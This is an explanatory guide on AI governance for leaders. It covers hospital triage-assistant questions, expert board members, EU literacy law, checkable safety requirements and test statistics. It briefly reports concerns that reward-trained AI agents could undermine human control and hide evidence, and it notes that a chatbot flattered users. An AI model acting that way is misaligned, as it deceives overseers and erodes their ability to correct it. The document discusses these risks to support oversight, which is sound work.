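| Who suffers most from its errors | Which patients does it serve worst? | "People who write poor English. It missed twice as many of their emergencies." | "It does very well on average." |
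| What counted as a pass | Who set the pass mark, and when? | "The medical director set it in March. The nurses ran the test in April." | "It passed all our safety tests." |
| What nobody tested | What did you leave out? | "Photographs. We have switched them off until we can test them." | "Our testing was comprehensive." |
| How the test differs from real use | How were the test messages unlike real ones? | "Nurses wrote them, so they described symptoms clearly. Patients at 3 a.m. often don't." | "The test was very realistic." |
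| What protects people when it makes a mistake | What happens after a bad reply? | "A filter alerts the nurse if a message mentions chest pain. It misses some misspellings, so she also reads every tenth reply." | "We have several layers of protection." |
| What changes with an update | Can the supplier change the model without our agreement? | "No. It gives us 14 days' notice, and we repeat the nurses' test before we accept the new version." | "Updates only make it better." |
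| How the hospital would notice a failure | If it began missing emergencies tonight, who would find out, and when? | "Emergency staff ask patients whether they messaged us first. The medical director gets a list every morning." | "We monitor it continuously." |
| Who can switch it off | Who can do it at 3 a.m., and what happens to the messages? | "The senior nurse on duty. We practised last month, and the messages went to the on-call doctor." | "We would escalate it to the right people." |

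A manager can test whether she knows enough by explaining all ten points to a patients' group without the engineers in the room. Her explanation needs to include the photographs, because she may have to decide whether to launch without them. It doesn't need to include how many weights the model has or how the training algorithm adjusts them, because none of her decisions depends on either.

Each good answer contains something another person could check, such as a name, a date or an admitted gap, so the manager can follow almost any answer with "Can I see that?" and ask for the March document with the pass mark in it. An engineer who gives an evasive answer may only be trying to spare a busy manager the details. Asking a second time usually takes a minute.

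When a leader asks about testing, "I don't know, but I'll find out by Thursday" is a good answer. If managers treat it as incompetence, staff will soon tell them the testing was comprehensive, whether or not it was. The OECD says organisations with few accidents have a "chronic sense of unease" and stop to investigate when something merely seems wrong, even though this produces many false alarms. It asks executives how they would first react if an operator had shut down an expensive plant. A nurse on a night shift will want to know how her manager would react before she switches off an AI system.

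The leader of an AI developer should be able to explain the same ten things, but some are harder to specify. The developer cannot list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so its leader should at least be able to say which uses the company tried to prevent and how people got round the safeguards. The worst credible failure may also be far worse than one missed heart attack.

The list's weakness is that a confident false answer can sound exactly like a true one. The manager can reduce this risk by putting the same questions separately to a nurse who ran the test and comparing the answers. That will expose some mistakes and most bluffing, but if the nurse and the engineer share a mistaken belief, the manager will probably adopt it too. The OECD tells leaders both to keep challenging their organisation and to defer to experts. Leaders can do both by challenging the evidence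 and deferring on the engineering, but someone has to notice when the evidence is bad. People disagree about whether that person can be an adviser.

### Advisers, expert directors or an expert in charge

Gesser, Juergens and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the American firm Debevoise & Plimpton, argue in *Board Oversight of AI* that basic AI literacy and good advice are enough for most boards. They point out that few people both know AI deeply and are qualified to be a director of a public company, and that very few companies depend on AI so heavily that they need such a person. If a board adds an AI expert, people may also ask why it has no expert on cybersecurity or political risk.

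Gesser and colleagues also think an expert can make a board worse. The other directors may defer to the expert, challenge management less and lose their reason to learn about AI themselves. Experts also often have conflicts of interest, such as shares in AI companies or business with suppliers. Instead of recruiting an expert, a board can ask management for regular reports, set up a committee of executives from across the company, and pay outside advisers to teach the directors and assess particular uses of AI.

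American company law supports this approach. Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on officers or outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within those people's competence. This helps protect directors from lawsuits, but it doesn't help a patient whom the assistant told to wait until morning. Choosing an adviser carefully is also difficult because the field is so young that it has no agreed qualifications. Gesser and colleagues do encourage boards to appoint an expert who would also be a good director in other respects.

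The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has final authority over the release of new models. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and evaluated advanced models for the American government. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, said that Christiano's technical judgement would strengthen its oversight. The Foundation added that it wanted people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

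The risks Christiano worries about show why a board might want someone like him. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) points out that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which he says could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and says these figures only express his subjective beliefs.

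If OpenAI's head of research told the committee that the three-year risk was 0.1%, a member without technical training could do little except compare the two men's reputations. An expert could ask which experiments the lower figure depended on, and might notice that they did not test for the behaviour in question. The expert might not settle the argument, but the committee would at least know what the two men disagreed about.

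Christiano's appointment also confirms some of the lawyers' warnings. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, so he may now have to oversee uses of his own ideas. He remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will now stay out of all its model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI. Experts are so scarce that his appointment at OpenAI limits the help he can give the government. Christiano says that his joining is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

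Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the US Navy's nuclear fleet, thought the person in charge had to be an expert. In *Doing a Job*, a speech at Columbia University, he attacked the idea of a "universal manager" who can run anything without knowing much about the work. *It's Rickover Time* (Defense News, 2020) quotes one of his examples. Large companies kept offering to do government-funded studies of small, fast ships with small, cheap, light reactors. Officers trained as managers found the proposals enticing because they could not see the technical flaws. A hospital manager listening to a sales pitch for an AI product is in much the same position.

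Yang's *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship* quotes Rickover as saying, seven years into his system for choosing officers, that he had never accepted one without an interview. In advice reproduced by NDIA, an American defence industry association, he told managers to use simple, direct means to find out in detail what was going on, and admitted that this involved "constant drudgery". He dismissed "management information systems" as gimmicks for people who would not make the effort.

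Rickover also had a staff who could judge contractors' work. According to the Naval Submarine League, a highly qualified technical organisation directed the naval reactor programme, and many of the civilian programme's later problems came from not having one. When a government laboratory would not accept technical direction from Rickover's staff, he gradually moved its work on the first submarine reactor to a plant run by Westinghouse.

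By 1976, no accident had damaged the fuel in the navy's reactors, according to a summary of a congressional hearing, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1976). Rickover told Congress in 1979 that the navy had 115 nuclear submarines in operation (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*).

The navy's record cannot show how much of this was due to Rickover's own expertise. He also had military discipline and carefully chosen officers, and he spent most of his 1979 testimony on training reactor operators. He could rely on physics that engineers understood well, whereas an equally gifted AI engineer still could not predict much of a model's behaviour. Putting an expert in charge also does not guarantee safety. Boeing had an engineer as chief executive when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

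### What studies of expert leaders and boards show

The best-known evidence for expert leaders comes from hospitals. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, took the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders, and heart disease and surgery) from a 2009 magazine ranking and checked which of the 300 chief executives had a medical degree. In cancer, 51 of the 100 did, and 33 of those 51 ran hospitals in the top half of the list. Nationwide, doctors led only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals.

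The magazine scored hospitals out of 100 for their resources, their patients' death rates and their reputation among doctors, with a small weight for patient safety. Cancer hospitals run by doctors averaged 31.6, compared with 23.6 for those run by other managers. In all three specialties, hospitals run by doctors scored eight or nine points higher on average. The result did not change when Goodall accounted for the number of beds, and it also held among hospitals that appeared in only one of the three lists.

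The association is strong, but it leaves most of the differences between hospitals unexplained. In cancer care, whether the chief executive was a doctor accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores. Goodall says her study does not prove that doctors make better leaders, because the best hospitals may be more likely to look for doctors to lead them. Part of the score also came from a survey of doctors, who might think better of a hospital run by a doctor.

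Basketball gives better evidence about cause and effect, because teams change coaches often and researchers can measure the results exactly. Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2008), in *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 15,000 professional games. A coach's playing ability roughly 20 years earlier strongly predicted the team's success, and the effect showed within 12 months of the coach's arrival. The timing makes it less likely that the success came first, although an improving team might still attract a famous coach. A basketball coach also sees the result of every decision within days, whereas an AI developer may not see a rare failure for years.

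The most relevant study of boards is by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards*. They searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 American companies, each with more than $1 billion in revenue, for 162 words connected with AI and other new technologies. They called a board "savvy" if at least three of its directors qualified in this search, and 26% of boards met that standard. Companies with savvy boards had an average return on equity (annual profit as a share of what shareholders have invested) 10.9 percentage points above their industry, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below.

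The study's history is a reason for caution. In 2019, the team used an older list of words and found that companies with savvy boards had better financial results. When they used the same list in 2024, 72% of boards qualified and the relationship had disappeared. It came back after they updated the list. Woerner's explanation, that old digital skills had become common and newer ones now made the difference, is plausible. But changing the measure after it stopped working gave the researchers a second chance to find a relationship, and they would need to test the new list on later data to show that the result was not luck.

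Even a reliable relationship would not show that savvy directors made the companies richer. Companies with savvy boards were much larger on average, and a large, successful company can more easily attract directors who know about AI. Directors' biographies also reflect what a company wants to advertise about them. Finally, a high return on equity does not mean that a company's AI systems are safe.

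Data breaches would be a better measure of whether a board prevents harm, but they are difficult to interpret too. A company may recruit a technology expert because it just had a breach. A board that understands computers may also discover and disclose breaches that another board would miss. Either way, boards with experts could appear to have more breaches even if the experts prevented some. A convincing study would need to follow companies for years before and after an expert joined, and compare them with similar companies that appointed nobody.

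Woerner does report one result relevant to the lawyers' fear that everyone would defer to the expert. In the 2019 study, companies with only one or two savvy directors did no better financially than companies with none. One board chair said that a single such director hadn't changed much, that two mostly talked to each other, and that with three, digital matters came up in every conversation. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* similarly describes markets in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia where many companies had expert directors but fewer had integrated them into the work of the full board. So a company that appoints one AI expert and does nothing more may gain very little.

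This evidence is too weak to settle the argument, so how much expertise leaders need has to depend mainly on the decisions they make. A hospital manager buying an AI assistant for a narrow purpose can probably manage with the ten answers and a competent adviser who is not paid by the supplier. A company building the most capable models faces questions that its own experts disagree about, so several of the people who can block a release should be able to follow the technical argument. Rickover's standard is too high for ministers, who get their jobs by winning elections and often change departments, but they can insist that the officials who run AI programmes meet it.

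### What the EU's literacy duty requires

European law gives limited guidance on how much technical knowledge a leader needs. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 to organisations that develop or use AI systems. Its original wording, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 4) — General Provisions*, required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy".

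The EU softened this in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Organisations now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but Article 4 explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing any particular person's level. They must still take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means", which requires effort but not success and is stricter than a purely voluntary scheme.

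According to the German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, organisations need no certificates, standard courses or AI officer to comply with Article 4. The regulator advises them to keep good records of their training, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm. Enforcement was due to begin on 3 August 2026, with penalties that depend on national law, according to the National Law Review.

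The duty covers staff and others who deal with the "operation and use" of AI systems on the organisation's behalf. A non-executive director who approves a system but never uses it may well fall outside that description. A hospital could probably comply by running a sensible course for its nurses and recording who attended, even if nobody on its board could say what the assistant's worst failure would be. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests training in stages, starting with the basics of AI, then covering the systems the organisation uses, and then each person's role. A hospital could make the ten questions the final stage for its managers and directors, although the law doesn't require it to.

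### Using AI to question management

Directors could also ask an AI system to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Ammanath suggests that a chatbot could help them learn by summarising and explaining how AI works and what its limits are. CFI.co's *Boards and AI* (2026) predicts that AI will let boards assess executives' decisions more continuously and compare them with those of other companies, while leaving the final judgement to the board. Neither tests whether directors who use such tools ask better questions.

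AI chatbots should be good at some of this work. A director who is too embarrassed to ask a colleague what a false negative is can ask a chatbot. A chatbot can also compare this quarter's report with the last one and flag that a table of errors is missing, or check a 200-page board paper against the ten questions and list those management has not answered.

A director who knows little about AI will find it hard to tell when a chatbot is wrong. The chatbot may also agree too readily with what the director seems to believe, as ChatGPT did with users in April 2025. If the chatbot was made by the company under scrutiny, or by the supplier whose system the board is reviewing, the director should use a different one. Pasting confidential test results into a public chatbot may also expose them.

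A board can test a tool that suggests questions before relying on it. The company secretary could give it the papers for an old project that went wrong, leaving out everything written after the failure, and check whether its questions cover what failed. If it produces 40 reasonable questions and the important one is number 37, directors with ten minutes for the item will probably never reach it.

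## How to write a safety requirement that can be checked

A board that can explain what an AI system does and how it might fail still has to write down what it will accept. Suppose a hospital group wants an assistant to sort the messages that patients send through its website. The assistant marks each message as urgent, for a nurse to read immediately, or as ordinary, for a clinic to answer the next day. It doesn't reply to patients. The first draft of the requirement says that the assistant "must identify emergencies reliably". Everyone can agree to this draft because it leaves them free to decide later what "reliably" means.

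The group receives 200,000 messages a month. About one in 500 describes an emergency, so 400 patients a month need help quickly. An assistant that missed 20 of them would still catch 95%, which a supplier could reasonably call reliable. An assistant that marked every message as ordinary would be right 99.8% of the time and miss all 400. (All the figures about this hospital group are fictional.)

The board can turn the draft into something a stranger could check by working through five steps in order:

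1. Name the harm and the people who would suffer it.
2. Trace how the system could cause it.
3. Decide how much of it is tolerable.
4. State the conditions in which the system may operate.
5. Name the evidence, the person who checks it, what happens if the system fails, and who may grant a waiver.

A team that starts with the evidence is likely to write its requirement around the tests it already has.

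### The harm and its causes

A missed emergency is an error by the assistant, and the harm is that someone having a stroke waits until the next day for an answer, and dies or loses the use of an arm. Describing the harm prompts the board to ask who is likely to suffer it. Suppose 40 of the 400 emergencies each month come from patients who write poor English, and the assistant misses one of those 40. Its overall miss rate is 0.25%, but the rate for these patients is 2.5%. A limit on the overall rate would allow this, so the board needs a separate limit for the patients the assistant serves worst. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions a similar practice in the American oil and gas industry, where facilities must meet stricter limits if they put schools, hospitals or prisons at risk.

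The board's staff then identify possible causes of the harm. The stroke patient might wait because she wrote only that her arm "feels funny", because she sent a photograph that the assistant cannot read, or because a software update changed how the assistant handles short messages. Even if the assistant marked her message as urgent, she might wait because the nurse had 60 others to read first.

Koessler and colleagues call a map of such pathways a risk model, and engineers have standard methods for drawing one. In failure mode and effects analysis, they ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis, they look for instructions that would be dangerous if given at the wrong time or not given at all. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research by Rismani and colleagues in which both methods revealed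 hazards in machine-learning systems, although developers also had to keep monitoring the systems after release.

Nurses can contribute a lot to this step because they know how frightened patients write. In this case, the exercise also shows that an assistant that passed every test could still harm patients if too few nurses were on duty, so the requirement has to cover nurse staffing as well as the AI model.

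### How British regulators decide what is tolerable

A board can't realistically require that no emergencies be missed. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that the only way to eliminate all risk from an activity is to stop doing it. Even if the hospital group had nurses read all 200,000 messages, tired nurses would miss some emergencies.

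HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. HSE says this region starts at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear the risk for the good of society. In the bottom region, risks are "broadly acceptable" because they resemble risks people ignore in daily life. Britain's nuclear regulator draws that line at one in a million. Between these regions, people tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

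The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would clearly be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not.

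In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a precaution is justified only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, an organisation may have to pay for a precaution even when its costs exceed its benefits, unless the costs are grossly disproportionate. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, mentions a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefits near the top of the tolerable region. It also gives operators two questions to answer: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A board can put both questions to its engineers as written.

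Inspectors can usually skip the calculation and compare a company's precautions with established good practice. If a new technology has no established practice, HSE expects companies to work from first principles. A hospital group with a new kind of AI assistant is probably in that position.

HSE describes the numerical limits as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation about what people value. For example, the government began to license companies that offer adventure activities after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. It did so because the public expected a very high standard of care, even though few people had died doing these activities. Regulators disagree even more about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million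 to one in 100 billion.

The board can also make the same risk look large or small by changing the denominator. Suppose the group has 600,000 patients, and one in 20 missed emergencies ends in a death that quicker help would have prevented. One missed emergency a month then causes 0.6 deaths a year, which is one in a million per patient and sounds broadly acceptable. But for a patient who has an emergency, the risk is one in 8,000. The second figure is fairer because the assistant's main job is to find those patients.

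### Missed emergencies and false alarms

The board decides to tolerate one missed emergency a month, or 0.25% of the 400. It must also consider false alarms, because an assistant that marked every message as urgent would meet that limit. The assistant scores each message for urgency, and the engineers choose the score at which it alerts a nurse. If they lower that score, the assistant catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms. The engineers offer the board three settings.

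| Setting | Emergencies missed per month | Emergencies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 399 | 9,980 (5% of ordinary messages) |
| Middle | 4 | 396 | 3,992 (2%) |
| Relaxed | 20 | 380 | 998 (0.5%) |

With the cautious setting, nurses read 25 false alarms for every real emergency. If each message takes three minutes, they spend about 520 hours a month on them. The middle setting would save 300 of those hours, but three more patients with emergencies would wait until the next day each month. The cautious setting therefore requires about 100 extra hours of nursing time for each additional emergency it catches.

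At £30 an hour, that is £3,000 per emergency, or £60,000 for each death prevented if one missed emergency in 20 is fatal. HSE's withdrawn guidance put the value of preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the cost is far from grossly disproportionate. But the calculation assumes the group can hire two more nurses. If it has to take them from a ward, patients there may die instead. A nurse who has just read 25 harmless messages may also skim the next one, so the cautious setting could catch fewer emergencies in practice than in the test.

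The engineers can measure how many more false alarms the model raises for each additional emergency it catches, and they may be able to build a better model that reduces both errors. They cannot say whether catching more emergencies is worth the nurses' time, because they do not run the wards or answer to the patients. The Open University teaches the same division of labour for all risks. Scientists measure a risk and explain the uncertainty, and society as a whole decides what is tolerable, with no group's view automatically taking priority. A hospital board is also only one group, so it should ask patients before it decides.

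### The finished requirement

Suppose the board chooses the cautious setting and hires the nurses. It still has to say what "one a month" means. An assistant that misses one emergency a month on average will, purely by chance, miss two or more in about one month in four. A rule that it must never miss more than one would have the hospital switching off a satisfactory system about three times a year. The board therefore sets a limit on the average and a separate trigger for a very bad month:

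- Version 4 of the assistant may sort messages in English from adults, as long as at least one nurse with no other duties is reading the messages it marks as urgent.
- Over 12 months, it may miss no more than one emergency in 400, and no more than one in 200 among patients who write poor English. It may raise false alarms on no more than 5% of ordinary messages.
- A message is an emergency if two out of three emergency doctors, who have not seen how the assistant sorted it, say that the patient needed help within an hour.
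- The hospital's clinical audit team tests the assistant before launch and before anyone installs a new version. Every month, it also checks whether patients who arrived as emergencies had sent messages that the assistant marked as ordinary.
- If the assistant fails the test, the group does not use it. If the audit team finds four missed emergencies in a calendar month, the duty manager sends every message to nurses until the board has met.
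- Only the medical director may grant a waiver. It must be in writing, give a reason, expire within 30 days and go to the board.

An assistant that meets the limit would miss four or more emergencies in about one month in 50. If it got worse and missed an average of four a month, it would set off the trigger in more than half of all months. The requirement still has weak points. The doctors may disagree about what counts as an emergency, and the audit team will not hear about a patient who went to another group's hospital. The test also needs well over a thousand emergencies to show that the miss rate is this low.

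### Four kinds of requirement

The limit on missed emergencies is an outcome limit. It restricts the harm, or something close to it, and lets the engineers choose the method, like the performance-based rules in building codes. A team can technically meet such a limit by influencing the count. For example, the hospital's engineers might persuade the doctors to define emergencies more narrowly, which would lower the miss rate without any patient getting help sooner.

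*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set outcome limits for the most capable AI systems and require developers to show that they stay below them. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These limits cover no stated period, and it is difficult to see how anyone could check them. Christiano's 4% estimate for a loss of control in the next year is 4,000 times the first limit.

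A capability threshold triggers a decision when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a toxin, even if no one has used it that way. This suits harms so severe that even one occurrence would be too many, because the developer can test for the capability before release. A team can technically meet the requirement with weak tests, for example by giving up after a few attempts or withholding tools that real users would have.

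Lawmakers also set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger, so they would use it only to select models for closer examination.

A required process is useful when nobody knows what result to demand, as with *E. coli* in meat plants, and anyone can check that people followed it. But suppose the hospital required doctors to reread 500 of the messages marked as ordinary each month. With one missed emergency among nearly 190,000 such messages, they would find one about every 32 years, so the hospital could comply perfectly and learn almost nothing. Compliance can also hide serious problems. Kierans and colleagues describe research by Juraku and Sugawara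 that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

An outright ban requires no estimates. It works best when engineers can remove the ability. If the board bans the assistant from deleting messages, an auditor can check whether its account has permission to delete them. A ban is harder to enforce when the assistant keeps the ability, because nobody can test every message a patient might write. Teams can also get around a ban by renaming the behaviour. For example, if the board bans the assistant from diagnosing patients, a team may have it offer "possible explanations" instead.

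The board will probably want several of these types of requirement. An outcome limit is best where the harm happens often enough to count, and a ban is best where engineers can remove the assistant's ability to take the banned action. The group might also add a capability threshold that requires new approval for any update that lets the assistant reply to patients. Required processes should support the other three.

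### What AI developers have written

One of OpenAI's capability thresholds, for AI that improves itself, is among the more precise in frontier safety frameworks. A model crosses it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and sustaining that pace for several months. An outsider with access to OpenAI's records could compare the dates, but would have to ask OpenAI what counts as a generation and how many months "several" means. Because the pace must last several months, nobody could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold until the acceleration that worried OpenAI had been under way for months.

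In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which they later revised. They graded the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers gave each framework a first score from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and two more checked the scores for consistency. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

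The second column of scores covers the group of criteria that deals with tolerable risk and thresholds.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
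| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

No company stated how likely a given amount of harm would have to be to become unacceptable. xAI set the amount at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. HSE considers a statement of risk meaningless unless it gives both the amount of harm and its probability. Yet ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model.

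A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54% on the benchmark, three times the median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and the industry is young, but immature science cannot fully explain them.

The ranking deserves less trust than the findings about missing numbers, which are backed by the quotations Stelling and colleagues publish for every score. The study grades documents rather than conduct, so a company can earn marks for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another rating, by AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

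Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The penalty makes a promise worth more to the public, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to take the numbers out of it.

### Three vague requirements rewritten

The first two requirements below could come from the hospital group. The third resembles Meta's framework, which aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining that term.

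| Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|
| Clinicians must maintain effective oversight. | A nurse reads every message marked as urgent within 15 minutes of its arrival. She can change the label without asking anyone. |
| The assistant must treat patients fairly. | In the audit team's test, the miss rate for patients over 75, and for those who write poor English, is no more than twice the overall rate. |
| Safeguards must reduce the risk of misuse to moderate levels. | Ten outside specialists, with the same access as customers, each spend 40 hours trying to get instructions for making any of 20 listed toxins. If one succeeds, the company does not release the model. |

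The new versions are longer and easier to fail, so a team will probably resist them. They are also easier to argue with, because a nurse can object that 15 minutes is too long for a stroke but has nothing specific to dispute in the word "effective".

A requirement can include a number and still be a poor one. Stelling and colleagues suggest an example of a measurable threshold, which is that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's safeguards should succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The third rewritten requirement therefore counts the people who succeed instead of the number of successful attempts.

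### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

An AI developer cannot count catastrophes that have not happened the way a hospital can count missed emergencies. It can instead set a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, or rely on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle but capability thresholds are more usable for now.

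One argument for using risk thresholds rather than capability thresholds is that the public cares about harm, and a capability is only a proxy for it. A model that could help make a weapon is less dangerous if few people want the weapon or if society has good defences. Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers in the same units, so it might notice that it accepts ten times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. And if the company fixes its limit beforehand, it cannot change the limit to fit the estimated risk of an expensive new model.

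The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks well. Suppose a developer will tolerate adding 1 in 10,000 to the annual probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If ten groups a year would attempt one with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. If 100 groups would try, the limit is 1 in 1,000,000. An intelligence agency might have some idea of how many groups would try, but the developer probably does not, and a team that wants to launch can assume ten. Koessler and colleagues accept that a risk threshold gives companies a stronger incentive to produce low estimates.

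They therefore recommend that a company first set risk thresholds, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above them, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. In the example, biologists would identify the laboratory tasks a model would have to help with to raise a group's chances by 1 in 100,000, and engineers would test the model on those tasks. The figure of ten groups would still be a guess, but it would be written down so that others could dispute it.

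Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. That is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it allows a company to note a high risk estimate and release the model anyway. They also suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto, and this would help prevent such releases. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set these thresholds.

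Whoever sets a risk threshold also has to define which harms count, over what period and where. Splitting a risk into categories can hide the total. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch dangers to 30 in a million, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A developer with ten separate thresholds at the same level could be accepting a total risk almost ten times as high as any one threshold.

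It makes sense to count only the risk that a model adds, but the baseline for measuring that risk is harder to define. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can justify recklessness by pointing at the others. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta contained wording that measured risk relative to competitors or existing models.

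### Requirements that are out of date or too strict

Engineers may object that a fixed requirement will soon be obsolete or will keep a useful system from people who need it, and both can happen.

How quickly a requirement becomes outdated depends on what it regulates. Under American aviation guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. This limit can outlast many generations of aircraft because it does not depend on how engineers build them. A threshold based on computing power will become outdated sooner, because developers keep learning to get better performance from the same amount of computing. Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds "future-proof" for this reason, though checking them takes expertise, as does checking performance-based building rules.

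The hospital's board can put the limits on harm in the requirement itself, keep technical details in an annex, and review both every March. HSE presses for stronger controls if a hazard proves worse than people thought, and it should accept weaker ones if the hazard proves milder. But the board should not apply a looser limit to a version that has already taken the test.

The complaint that strict requirements rule out useful systems is sometimes right. EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks* reports that when HSE launched *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Bill Callaghan, chair of the commission that oversaw it, said that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated" and that the aim was to secure the benefits of work while controlling the risks. Suppose nurses at the hospital group now read messages in the order they arrive, and six patients a month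 with emergencies wait too long. An assistant that missed three a month would fail the board's requirement, even though half as many patients would wait too long.

Rejecting that assistant would be a mistake. The board can openly correct its limit to allow three missed emergencies a month for the first year and one a month after that. The requirement should state from the start when the stricter limit takes effect, and the board should ask each quarter what more the engineers could do and why they have not done it.

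The developer of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon cannot use this argument so easily. The hospital's patients face the same kind of harm with or without the assistant, so the board can directly compare the harm in each case. The developer would have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a very large number of deaths, and many of the people who might die would never have used the model.

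## Judging the evidence that a requirement has been met

The hospital group's board has said that its message-sorting assistant may miss no more than one emergency in 400. A month before the launch, the head of engineering tells the board that the assistant sorted 300 emergency messages in a test and caught every one. Most directors would find this reassuring. But an assistant that misses four times as many emergencies as the board allows could produce the same result. (The figures about the hospital group are still invented.)

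### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the assistant misses 1% of emergencies. It has a 99% chance of catching each one, so its chance of catching 300 in a row is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. If it missed more than 1%, it would be even less likely to catch all 300. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time, and they call this 95% confidence. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

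The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If a system has no failures in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For the hospital group, that is 3/300, or 1%, which amounts to four missed emergencies a month. To support the board's limit of 0.25%, the assistant would need to handle about 1,200 emergencies without missing one.

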